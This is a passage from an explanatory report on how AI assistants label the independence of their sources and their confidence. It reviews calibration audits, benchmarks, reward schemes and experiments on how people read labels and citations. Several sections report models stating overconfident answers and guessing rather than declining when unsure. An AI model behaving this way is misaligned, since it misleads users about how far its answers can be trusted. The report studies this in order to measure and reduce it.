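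Machine-written pages can share errors without coordination. Several websites might ask the same model to write about the factory and publish the same mistake. Kawada and Kellis warn that AI agents with a common model or search collection may provide much less independent information than one would expect from their number. *RAG Collapse* (2026) adds that an assistant's answers should reflect the range of answers on the internet, but lose that range when the retrieved pages are the model's own writing. None of these methods would reliably detect that differently worded pages came from the same model.

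Grouping too much is also a mistake. Two reporters who visit the factory separately will produce similar articles, and software that groups everything about one event would discard the second as a copy. Even within a correct group, the assistant should keep details that appear on only one page. Liu and colleagues found that giving a model all four passages from one document, instead of one, increased the document's influence by 3 to 30 points without increasing the number of records.

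### Finding contradictions and writing the label

Models are better at noticing that documents disagree than at identifying which side each one supports. In Naphade's tests, they detected about 90% of conflicts but assigned documents to the correct side only about 76% of the time. They did especially badly when most of the documents agreed. In the factory search, four pages report the closure and one forum post denies it, so an assistant could miss the denial or count it as a fifth report of the closure.

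A model may also treat missing evidence as a contradiction. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 too often judged scientific claims refuted when a simple search had failed to find support. The missing company notice should lower confidence in the closure only if the company would normally have published one by now, and the label shouldn't present it as a denial.

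The label then needs a way to express partial independence. *Counting Copies as Evidence* (2026), a position paper by Irwan Rahadi, proposes one. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method estimates a provenance graph, a map of which pages derive from which. It then calculates an effective number of independent pieces of evidence and gives groups of copies less weight when choosing an answer.

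A classic formula, which Shao and colleagues quote, shows how such a count can work. For *k* numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Four estimates count as four independent estimates if their errors are uncorrelated, as 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5, and as one if they are copies. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred estimates count as just under two. In Shao's experiment, which used yes-or-no reports, three agreeing reports from one source counted as 1.7 independent reports when the correlation was 0.3, and as 1.3 when it was 0.6.

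Nobody knows the correlation for a typical pair of web pages, so printing "1.6 sources" would suggest more knowledge than the assistant has. A description is safer: "One news agency reports the closure and three sites reprint its story. One forum user denies it." If the assistant can't trace a page, it can label the page's origin as unknown instead of adding the page to the count.

None of these studies checked a finished label against the true number of independent sources. Errors in the earlier steps would carry through to the label. For instance, if the grouping software missed one reworded copy, the label would show two independent sources for the closure, and a user would have little reason to open the pages and discover the mistake.

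## Tests of how well models state their own confidence

A label such as "one news agency reports the closure" describes the evidence for a claim. Users may also want to know how likely the claim is to be true, which an assistant can express as a number, such as 80%, or a word, such as "likely". Its numbers are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely prove true. Developers can check this the way Mandel and Barnes checked the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

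### An audit of three labels

Suppose an assistant puts one of three labels on every claim, and its developer publishes the probability each label stands for. Auditors later determine whether each of 400 of those claims was true.

| Label | Published probability | Claims checked | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 95% | 200 | 186 | 93% | 2 points |
| Single source | 75% | 150 | 105 | 70% | 5 points |
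| Contested | 50% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 10 points |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps after weighting each by its number of claims:

(200 × 2 + 150 × 5 + 50 × 10) ÷ 400 = 4.1 points

The largest gap, for contested claims, is the least certain because it rests on only 50 claims. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, so the published 50% might be right. Each of the other two gaps could also be chance. But all three are in the same direction, so the labels are probably a little overconfident. The published figures imply about 328 true claims and the auditors found 311, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time if the claims were independent.

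Suppose another assistant labels every claim "78% likely to be true". Since 311 of the 400 claims are true, its calibration error is only 0.25 percentage points, which is lower than the error for the three labels. But its label is useless for deciding which claims to check, because it is the same for every claim.

The rival's single label lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. One way to measure this is to pick a true claim and a false claim at random and check which was given the higher probability. With the three labels, the true claim gets the higher probability 76% of the time, counting ties as half. With the single label, every pair is a tie, so the figure is 50%. The Brier score, which the Canadian study also used, is affected by both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. It is 0.144 for the three labels and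 0.173 for the single one.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. The developer could change the published figures for the labels to 93%, 70% and 40%, then check them on fresh claims. This wouldn't fix poor discrimination, because new figures don't help anyone tell true claims from false ones with the same label.

An average can also hide large differences between subjects. The 200 corroborated claims might include 140 about companies, of which 138 were true, and 60 about medicine, of which 48 were true. The label would then be right 99% of the time for companies but 80% for medicine, and someone with a medical question would be relying on a published figure of 95%.

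### Asking a model for a number

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how confident they were in their answers. The questions included science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

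In one study, language models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. The researchers used a task whose difficulty they could control. Each model was given a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and estimated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the actual chance was below 10%.

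Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on this task. The five reasoning models stated 54% confidence on average and had a 54% chance of being right. The other six stated 67% and had a 53% chance. Claude Haiku 3, the worst of them, averaged 80% confidence, and its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

A model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones just because its stated confidence changes too little with difficulty. For example, its accuracy might fall from 95% on easy questions to 40% on hard ones while its stated confidence falls only from 90% to 70%. A developer who audits labels on well-covered news should therefore expect the labels to be overconfident on obscure events.

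In another test, the models judged answers that someone else had supplied, about half of which were deliberately false. This task is closer to judging a claim on a web page, and the models tended to be overconfident here too.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including some newer ones, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed precise arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mostly because it was very sure of wrong answers.

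A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual confidence ratings improved on that score by 0.103 and Gemini's by 0.040, so the volunteer was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result comes from one person, who may simply have known when a search had found the answer.

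ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank the models' calibration by Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 comes out as the best calibrated even though it was underconfident on all four kinds of question. They have a reason for preferring this score, which is that calibration error depends on how researchers group the stated probabilities. The problem doesn't arise with three fixed labels, but it does when a model can say anything from 0 to 100.

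### Sampling, token probabilities and internal signals

A developer can also estimate confidence without asking the model for it, for example by putting the same question to the model many times. If 16 of 20 answers report that the factory has closed, the estimate is 80%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe this as a way to improve on a single stated number, though it requires running the model repeatedly. But the runs can share a mistake, just as three gradings by the same model can.

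Another method uses the probabilities with which a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). After "The factory is now", a model might give "closed" a probability of 0.9, or spread its probability over "closed", "open" and "operating". Entropy measures this spread, and low entropy suggests that the model is sure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When simply asked for a percentage, such models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The paper reports that entropy separates their right answers from their wrong ones substantially better than these percentages do.

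The same work included an attempt to train one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state a confidence that reflected how consistent its sampled answers were. The planned experiment failed, and it worked only with a change made afterwards. Token probabilities have drawbacks too. Many commercial providers don't release them, and a model may split probability between "closed" and "shut" even when there is no doubt that the factory closed.

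Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can use it to estimate the model's confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode well-calibrated information about whether they are right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. When the researchers adjusted the models' activity so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate, calibration error fell substantially. At least some overconfidence therefore seems to come from how models report their confidence, which makes it more plausible that training could reduce it.

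### Training for calibrated answers

A common training method gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this can encourage a model to guess when it is unsure. An answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.3, while admitting ignorance gets 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward by subtracting a Brier score. The model states a confidence *q* along with its answer and receives:

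*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the same answer, with its 30% chance of being right, the model scores an average of −0.4 if it states 100% confidence, 0 if it states 0%, and 0.09 if it states 30%, so it scores highest by stating the true probability. The model also still benefits from finding the most likely answer, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score an average of 0.36 when the model states 60%.

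This training substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of question not in the training data. It also worked better than training a separate program to attach confidence scores afterwards. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a medical model with a related scheme from Stangel and colleagues, which gives a large reward for a confident correct diagnosis and a large penalty for a confident wrong one. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning, before the final answer.

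All these methods need training questions with known answers. A developer could collect old reports of factory closures and check them against company filings. It would be harder to collect thousands of pairs of articles for which the developer knows whether one reporter relied on the other.

### How often current models guess

A model's choice to answer or decline a question shows something about its confidence, even if it never states a percentage. The AA-Omniscience test measures this choice with 3,000 factual questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, which runs the test. Models answer in their own words, without tools such as web search. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining. The name is easy to misread, because a rate of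 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

The October results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) are detailed enough to estimate the outcomes per 100 questions. The last column is the most useful for someone reading an answer.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
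| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its answers was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon declined half the questions and got about one in 25 of the rest wrong. A user who will check every answer may prefer the model that gives more of them, but one who is about to drive to the factory may prefer to be told that the assistant has no answer.

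OpenAI's models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The new model answered more questions correctly than any other except Claude Fable 5.2, but knowing more didn't make it better at declining questions it couldn't answer.

Models have still improved a lot in a year. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones and 100 when every answer is right. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, although on a revised version of the test.

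Declining to answer is a crude way to express doubt. A guess marked "30% likely" could be useful to someone deciding where to look next, but the guessing rate doesn't distinguish it from a wrong answer given with complete confidence. The models also had no web access, so the test covers what they remember, while an assistant that searches may go wrong by trusting a bad page.

### Forecasts against professionals

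Forecasting contests can directly compare the probabilities that AI systems and skilled people give to the same events. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters chosen for their track records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far too small to show which team was better (p = 0.935).

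On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of one team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the other's. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind the professionals. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, that gap means the bots gave it about 57%. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. In the same example, a gap of 0.26 points would mean 69.8% against 70%.

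These were the best of 274 bots, and a team of all of them lost to the professionals by 12 points. Individual professionals also took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. The result comes from carefully built systems, and an assistant that adds a percentage to an ordinary answer may do much worse.

A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its conclusion in the title of *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It reports that AI models haven't matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also says the Metaculus professionals have led "by a large margin" in every contest,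 which fairly describes the 2025 gaps but neither of the 2026 results.

Forecast scores combine calibration and discrimination, so the near-tie doesn't establish that the bots' 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. But it does make it hard to argue that AI systems can't produce useful probabilities. The professionals also set a much higher standard than the overconfident national security officials.

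### What models mean by "likely"

A well-calibrated number can still mislead if the assistant turns it into a word that the user reads differently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all gave the expected values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others somewhat higher numbers than people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The models' numbers also varied most for this word, which Sherman Kent left out of his chart.

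People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. If a model uses "unlikely" to mean 25% and its reader takes it to mean 18%, the reader will underestimate the risk even if the model's estimate was right. The gap seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the researchers consider the evidence only suggestive.

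These averages don't show how widely human readers disagree. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), another comparison of models with people, pools several earlier studies and puts "very likely" at 85%. Many of the people whose answers went into that figure would still misunderstand a model that used the phrase to mean exactly 85%.

Asking a model what number a word stands for tests how it reads the word, but an assistant also has to choose words. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. If 20 becomes "unlikely" and "unlikely" becomes 28, the error is 8 points. Frontier models were mostly consistent in both directions. For a few models, the second number was no closer to the original than chance would produce.

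Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression of uncertainty a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in models. An assistant summarising an analyst's report could therefore turn "likely" into "very likely" for a claim that matches its training data.

A developer can avoid much of this by having the model produce a number and an ordinary program convert it to a word from a published scale. The word will then always stand for the same range, which the assistant can print beside it, though the number must still be accurate.

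### Confidence in an answer and corroboration of a claim

An assistant may be 99% sure that Paris is the capital of France without having consulted any source. It would be right, but it would have no corroboration to report. Conversely, the reporters who each saw the locked factory gate corroborated one another about the gate, but it was still doubtful that the factory had closed.

The tests above all concern the first kind of statement. Michael et al. and ffrench-Constant et al. scored the probability that an answer was right. AA-Omniscience doesn't let models consult sources, and the Metaculus contest scores a bot's probability regardless of how many sources the bot used. Good results on any of these tests are therefore not evidence that a model can count independent sources.

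The two statements are easy to confuse in a product. A developer might print "corroborated" whenever a model's stated confidence exceeds 90%. Claims with that label could well prove true 95% of the time, and the label would pass an accuracy audit. But it would also appear on a closure known only from one official register.

The audit at the start of this section has the same limitation, because it checked only whether claims were true. Suppose the auditors now trace the sources of the 200 claims marked "corroborated". They find that 160 have at least two evidence roots, and 154 of these are true. The other 40 each come from a single story that several sites copied, and 32 of these are true. The total is still 186 true claims, or 93%, which is within two points of the label's published 95%, even though the label is wrong about the sourcing of one claim in five.

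A corroboration label therefore needs separate audits of whether the claims are true and whether the sources are independent. The second audit matters most when a source withdraws its story, because a user who sees "corroborated" will assume that another source still supports the claim, and none does for those 40 claims.

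## Experiments with people who read confidence and source labels on AI answers

An accurate label only helps if people understand it and respond sensibly. Suppose an assistant reports that the factory has closed and adds the words "single source, low confidence". The label could affect a user in four ways, and most experiments measure only one or two of them:

- Understanding: whether the user knows what "single source" and "low confidence" mean.
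- Trust: how sure the user feels about the answer or the assistant.
- Reliance: whether the user acts on the answer, for instance by cancelling a trip to the factory. A good label increases reliance on correct answers and reduces it on incorrect ones.
- Checking: whether the user opens the news story or phones the factory.

These effects don't always occur together. A label that made people reject every answer would reduce reliance on correct answers as well as incorrect ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools for checking AI answers, people's trust in the supporting information barely correlated (0.06) with how often they accepted the answers. So a finding that users trust one format more than another is weak evidence that they will make fewer mistakes with it.

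### What people take "confidence" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) conducted eight interviews, surveyed 1,000 people and ran an experiment with 5,151. All participants were Americans who already used AI chatbots.

In the interviews, the researchers showed people mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with marks such as "high confidence" or "85%". Everyone thought it would help to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

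Users may treat an answer differently depending on how they interpret its confidence label. Someone who takes "85%" as the chance that the answer is right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. Someone who takes it as the share of the answer that is right may rely on the main point and worry only about details. Someone who believes the AI has already checked the answer may see no need to check it, even if the developer added the label to encourage checking.

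Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, though some pointed out that it's unclear what a bare percentage measures. There were only eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, so the interviews can't show how common each reading is. Many of the intelligence analysts in Irwin and Mandel's experiments also confused confidence with probability, so the problem isn't limited to young chatbot users.

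About 95% of the survey's respondents said they verified AI answers some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. They most often searched online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday questions. People seem to want a confidence signal but seldom ask for one, which is a reason for an assistant to show it without being asked.

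Users also judge an answer's accuracy when it has no label. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared these judgments with the models' confidence. People who read a model's answer and its ordinary explanation were much worse calibrated than the model. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

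### First impressions of five formats

Warren and colleagues showed each person one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or a question about the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. The incorrect answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

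One group saw only the answer. The others saw it with one of five additions:

- a small label reading high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a larger speech bubble with the same information as the label
- icons of the sources
- icons of the sources, with a sentence about how far sources or experts agreed

People rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again. The table gives the main differences as effect sizes, which are differences between group averages divided by the standard deviation. A random person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time when the effect size is 0.16, and about 91% of the time when it is 1.94.

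| Comparison | Rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence label over percentage | Trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons over percentage | Trust | 0.16 |
| Source icons and sentence over bubble | Enough information to judge the answer | 0.14 |
| Source icons over bubble | Overall impression | 0.20 |
| Correct over incorrect answer | Perceived accuracy | 0.16 |
| Gardening over medical answer | Trust | 0.25 |
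| Correct over incorrect answer, once people knew which it was | Trust | 1.94 |

None of the formats changed trust significantly compared with the plain screenshot, and the topic mattered more than any label. Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, got the lowest trust ratings, so asking people which format they like is a poor way to predict how they will respond to it.

Comparing formats hides part of the labels' effect, because each confidence format showed a high mark to some people and a low mark to others. If high marks raise trust and low marks lower it, the effects can cancel out in the average. When the researchers separated the two groups, people who saw a high-confidence mark rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and people who saw a low-confidence mark rated it at 3.62. The difference in ratings between correct and incorrect answers was almost exactly the same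 size.

The researchers assigned the marks regardless of whether the answers were correct, so a high mark was no evidence that an answer was correct. The study therefore didn't measure how much accurate marks would help, but its results allow a rough estimate. The effects of the mark and of correctness seemed simply to add up. If so, marks that were always right would double the gap between people's ratings of correct and incorrect answers, from 0.15 points to 0.3, and marks that were always wrong would remove it.

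The differences between formats disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. This is expected, because a label is only a clue to whether an answer is right, and people don't need the clue once they know. Labels can still matter, because someone deciding whether to drive to the factory has to act on a first impression, without knowing whether the answer is right.

A wrong label could still damage trust in the chatbot. In the interviews, people said they would mind a confident mistake much more than an unnecessary warning. Warren and colleagues see support for this in the experiment, where trust fell more after confident wrong answers than after correct answers with a low-confidence mark. But that comparison mostly reflects correctness, because trust rose by 0.45 points on average when an answer proved correct and fell by 1.42 when it proved wrong. The mark made a much smaller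 difference. Trust fell by 0.57 points after a high mark and 0.41 after a low one, perhaps partly because people who saw a high mark started with more trust to lose.

The effect of a high or low confidence mark on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics, so these results don't support the suggestion in the study's discussion that the marks worked less well for medical questions. People did rate the medical answers lower whatever mark they saw.

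The sentence beside the source icons is the closest thing in the experiment to a corroboration label. The low-confidence version for the snake plant read, "Not many sources list these same instructions". This format did about as well as the other confidence marks on perceived accuracy. But the sentence didn't give the number of sources or mention copying between sources, and the medical version described disagreement between sources instead of a shortage of them.

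### Trust in citations that nobody opens

Many assistants already put links beside their claims. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how much the links themselves affect trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group's answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions.

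People gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, but five citations raised the ratings no more than one did. In the factory search, an assistant that cited the agency's story and its three reprints might gain no more trust than one that cited only the agency. Citing several independent reports might not add trust either, unless the assistant explained that they were independent.

People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. They could only discover that a citation was random by moving the mouse over its number, which revealed the web address. They checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations this way, or about 10%. Those who checked an answer with random citations trusted it about as much as other people trusted answers with no citations. People who checked generally trusted answers less, though this could be because doubtful people check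 more.

People responded better to invalid links in a larger experiment. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. The invalid links included broken and invented ones, which may have looked more plausible than a random citation. People shown links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

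Li and Aral also coloured parts of the text according to the model's confidence. One version marked only uncertain passages, in orange, and another also marked confident ones, in green. Both reduced trust, and the orange-only version reduced it more. According to the study's summary, showing confidence reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this because nobody saw green highlighting without orange.

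The highlighting also reduced clicking and the time people spent on an answer. A developer who marks doubtful claims to encourage checking might instead encourage users to move on without checking. But separate groups saw the links and the highlighting, so people who saw the highlighting may have had little to click on.

A change in trust doesn't by itself show whether a label helps. The invalid links increased trust without giving people any better reason to believe the answers. Researchers also have to vary whether the answers are right and measure what people do with them.

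### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight hard two-choice questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI gave either a bare answer or an answer with an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

| The AI's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall share of people's answers that were right |
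|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When the AI gave no explanation, sources increased participants' agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced their agreement with wrong ones by 10. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

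Even with sources, people did only slightly better than chance. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. People would have done better on easier questions with every format, and the gaps between formats might have been different.

The last two rows with explanations are the most relevant because real assistants usually explain their answers. In those rows, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 6 points instead of 10, and people still agreed with more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

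Sources also made people more confident when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers to those questions from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although about two thirds of those answers were still wrong. The sources were real and mostly accurate. If an assistant cited poor or invented sources, people might become more confident without making fewer mistakes.

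Some of the AI's explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, so other features of those questions could explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that people respond to a conflict when they see it. An assistant that puts the forum user's denial in the main answer may help more than one that leaves it behind a link.

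Earlier experiments tested hedges within the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system and less likely to rely on its wrong answers. The effect depended heavily on the exact phrasing.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

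| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People rarely used answers that began with the strongest hedges. This helps when the answer is wrong, but if an assistant began every answer that way, people would rarely use the correct ones either. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" suggests that a small change of wording can matter a lot, but it might be due to chance. All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase.

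### Who opens the sources

In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Another 45 opened at least one source on each of the four questions that had sources. The average rate of opening sources, 22% to 28% per question, therefore combines a small group who checked regularly with a majority who never checked.

Much of the benefit may have come from the people who did check the sources. When the AI gave sources but no explanation, people opened them for 28% of its wrong answers, and agreement with wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points. If only people who opened a source changed their minds, more than a third of them must have changed. In their comments, 45 participants said they had answered differently from the AI because the sources contradicted it.

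Putting the evidence on the same page as an AI's answer can greatly increase how often people check it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated its certainty, and participants could open two short documents in the same window. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

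This was a favourable test, because the participants' whole job was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and they had up to five minutes for each claim. Someone who quickly asks whether a factory is open has much less reason to read two documents. But the result agrees with the experiments on probability words, in which printing the meaning beside the word worked much better than putting it behind a link.

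Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. This gap is far larger than in the experiment with hard questions, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. People who rejected a verdict here could choose to do more research instead of picking the opposite answer.

The AI's stated certainty also influenced people, even though they had easy access to evidence. They used 63% of the verdicts with a high certainty number and 47% of those with a low one. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones.

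One group also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty which, somewhat like a corroboration label, pointed out where the documents agreed with the claim or conflicted with it. The explanation didn't significantly change how often people used correct or incorrect verdicts. The explanations may have been too hard to follow, since they compared fragments of text, and some participants found them contradictory. They also added less when people could read the documents themselves.

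Explanations reduced how much people read. Among people who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw a fuller explanation. A corroboration label might have the same effect. That would save users time when the label is accurate, but fewer of them would notice if the assistant had counted a reprint as a second source.

The researchers removed the names of the sources so that familiar names wouldn't bias people. Participants complained about this and tried to guess how reliable each document was from its format and language, and especially from whether it contained statistics. Some found documents with numbers more credible, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from. Leaving out source grades therefore doesn't stop users from judging sources, and may just lead them to use worse clues.

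### Learning from feedback

People might learn from experience how much to rely on an assistant's confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. On each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots for a second and saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right, immediately found out whether they were correct, and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

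The two colours actually had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time. The researchers assigned each person to one of four versions of it:

| Version of the AI | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
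| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI typically stated 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so people had to learn to reject answers given with, for example, 60% confidence. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

The reversed AI was more confident when it was wrong. Many people never adjusted, and 44% of those who used this version still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% did that badly with any other version. The 200 participants were divided among four versions, so the 44% is only about 20 people, but the difference is large. People can evidently correct for confidence that is too high or too low more easily than for confidence that is higher when the AI is wrong.

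The task was also much easier than learning to use a real assistant's labels. Someone who knew how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy could judge 97% of its answers correctly. In a pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer would have the higher confidence more than 99% of the time, compared with 76% for the three labels in the earlier audit example. People would need many more trials to learn a pattern as weak as the one in the audit example.

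Ordinary users rarely get feedback like this. A user wrongly told that a factory has closed will probably stay at home and may never learn that it was open, whereas a user wrongly told that it is open will drive there and find the gates locked. Users will therefore discover some kinds of error much more often than others, and could come to trust claims of closure too much because they never test them.

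In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 19% of users said they had never received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, and another 27% said they rarely had. Some of these people may have asked easy questions, while others may have missed errors because they didn't check. Either way, they would have had few opportunities to learn when to doubt the chatbot.

A user who does notice errors must also remember which label each answer had, across many different subjects. The developer may also replace the model in the meantime with one whose confidence means something different. The participants got fifty pieces of feedback on one task in about nine minutes, but a user could need months to get that many for a single label.

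Even regular feedback on whether claims were true would not show users whether the sources were independent. The earlier audit had the same limitation.

### Ratings on news and authorship labels

Experiments with ratings on news headlines give some idea of how users might respond to source grades. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines and say how likely they were to share them. One group saw no rating. Another saw labels from Ground News, which classifies the political leaning of news coverage. A third saw these labels reversed, and a fourth saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy.

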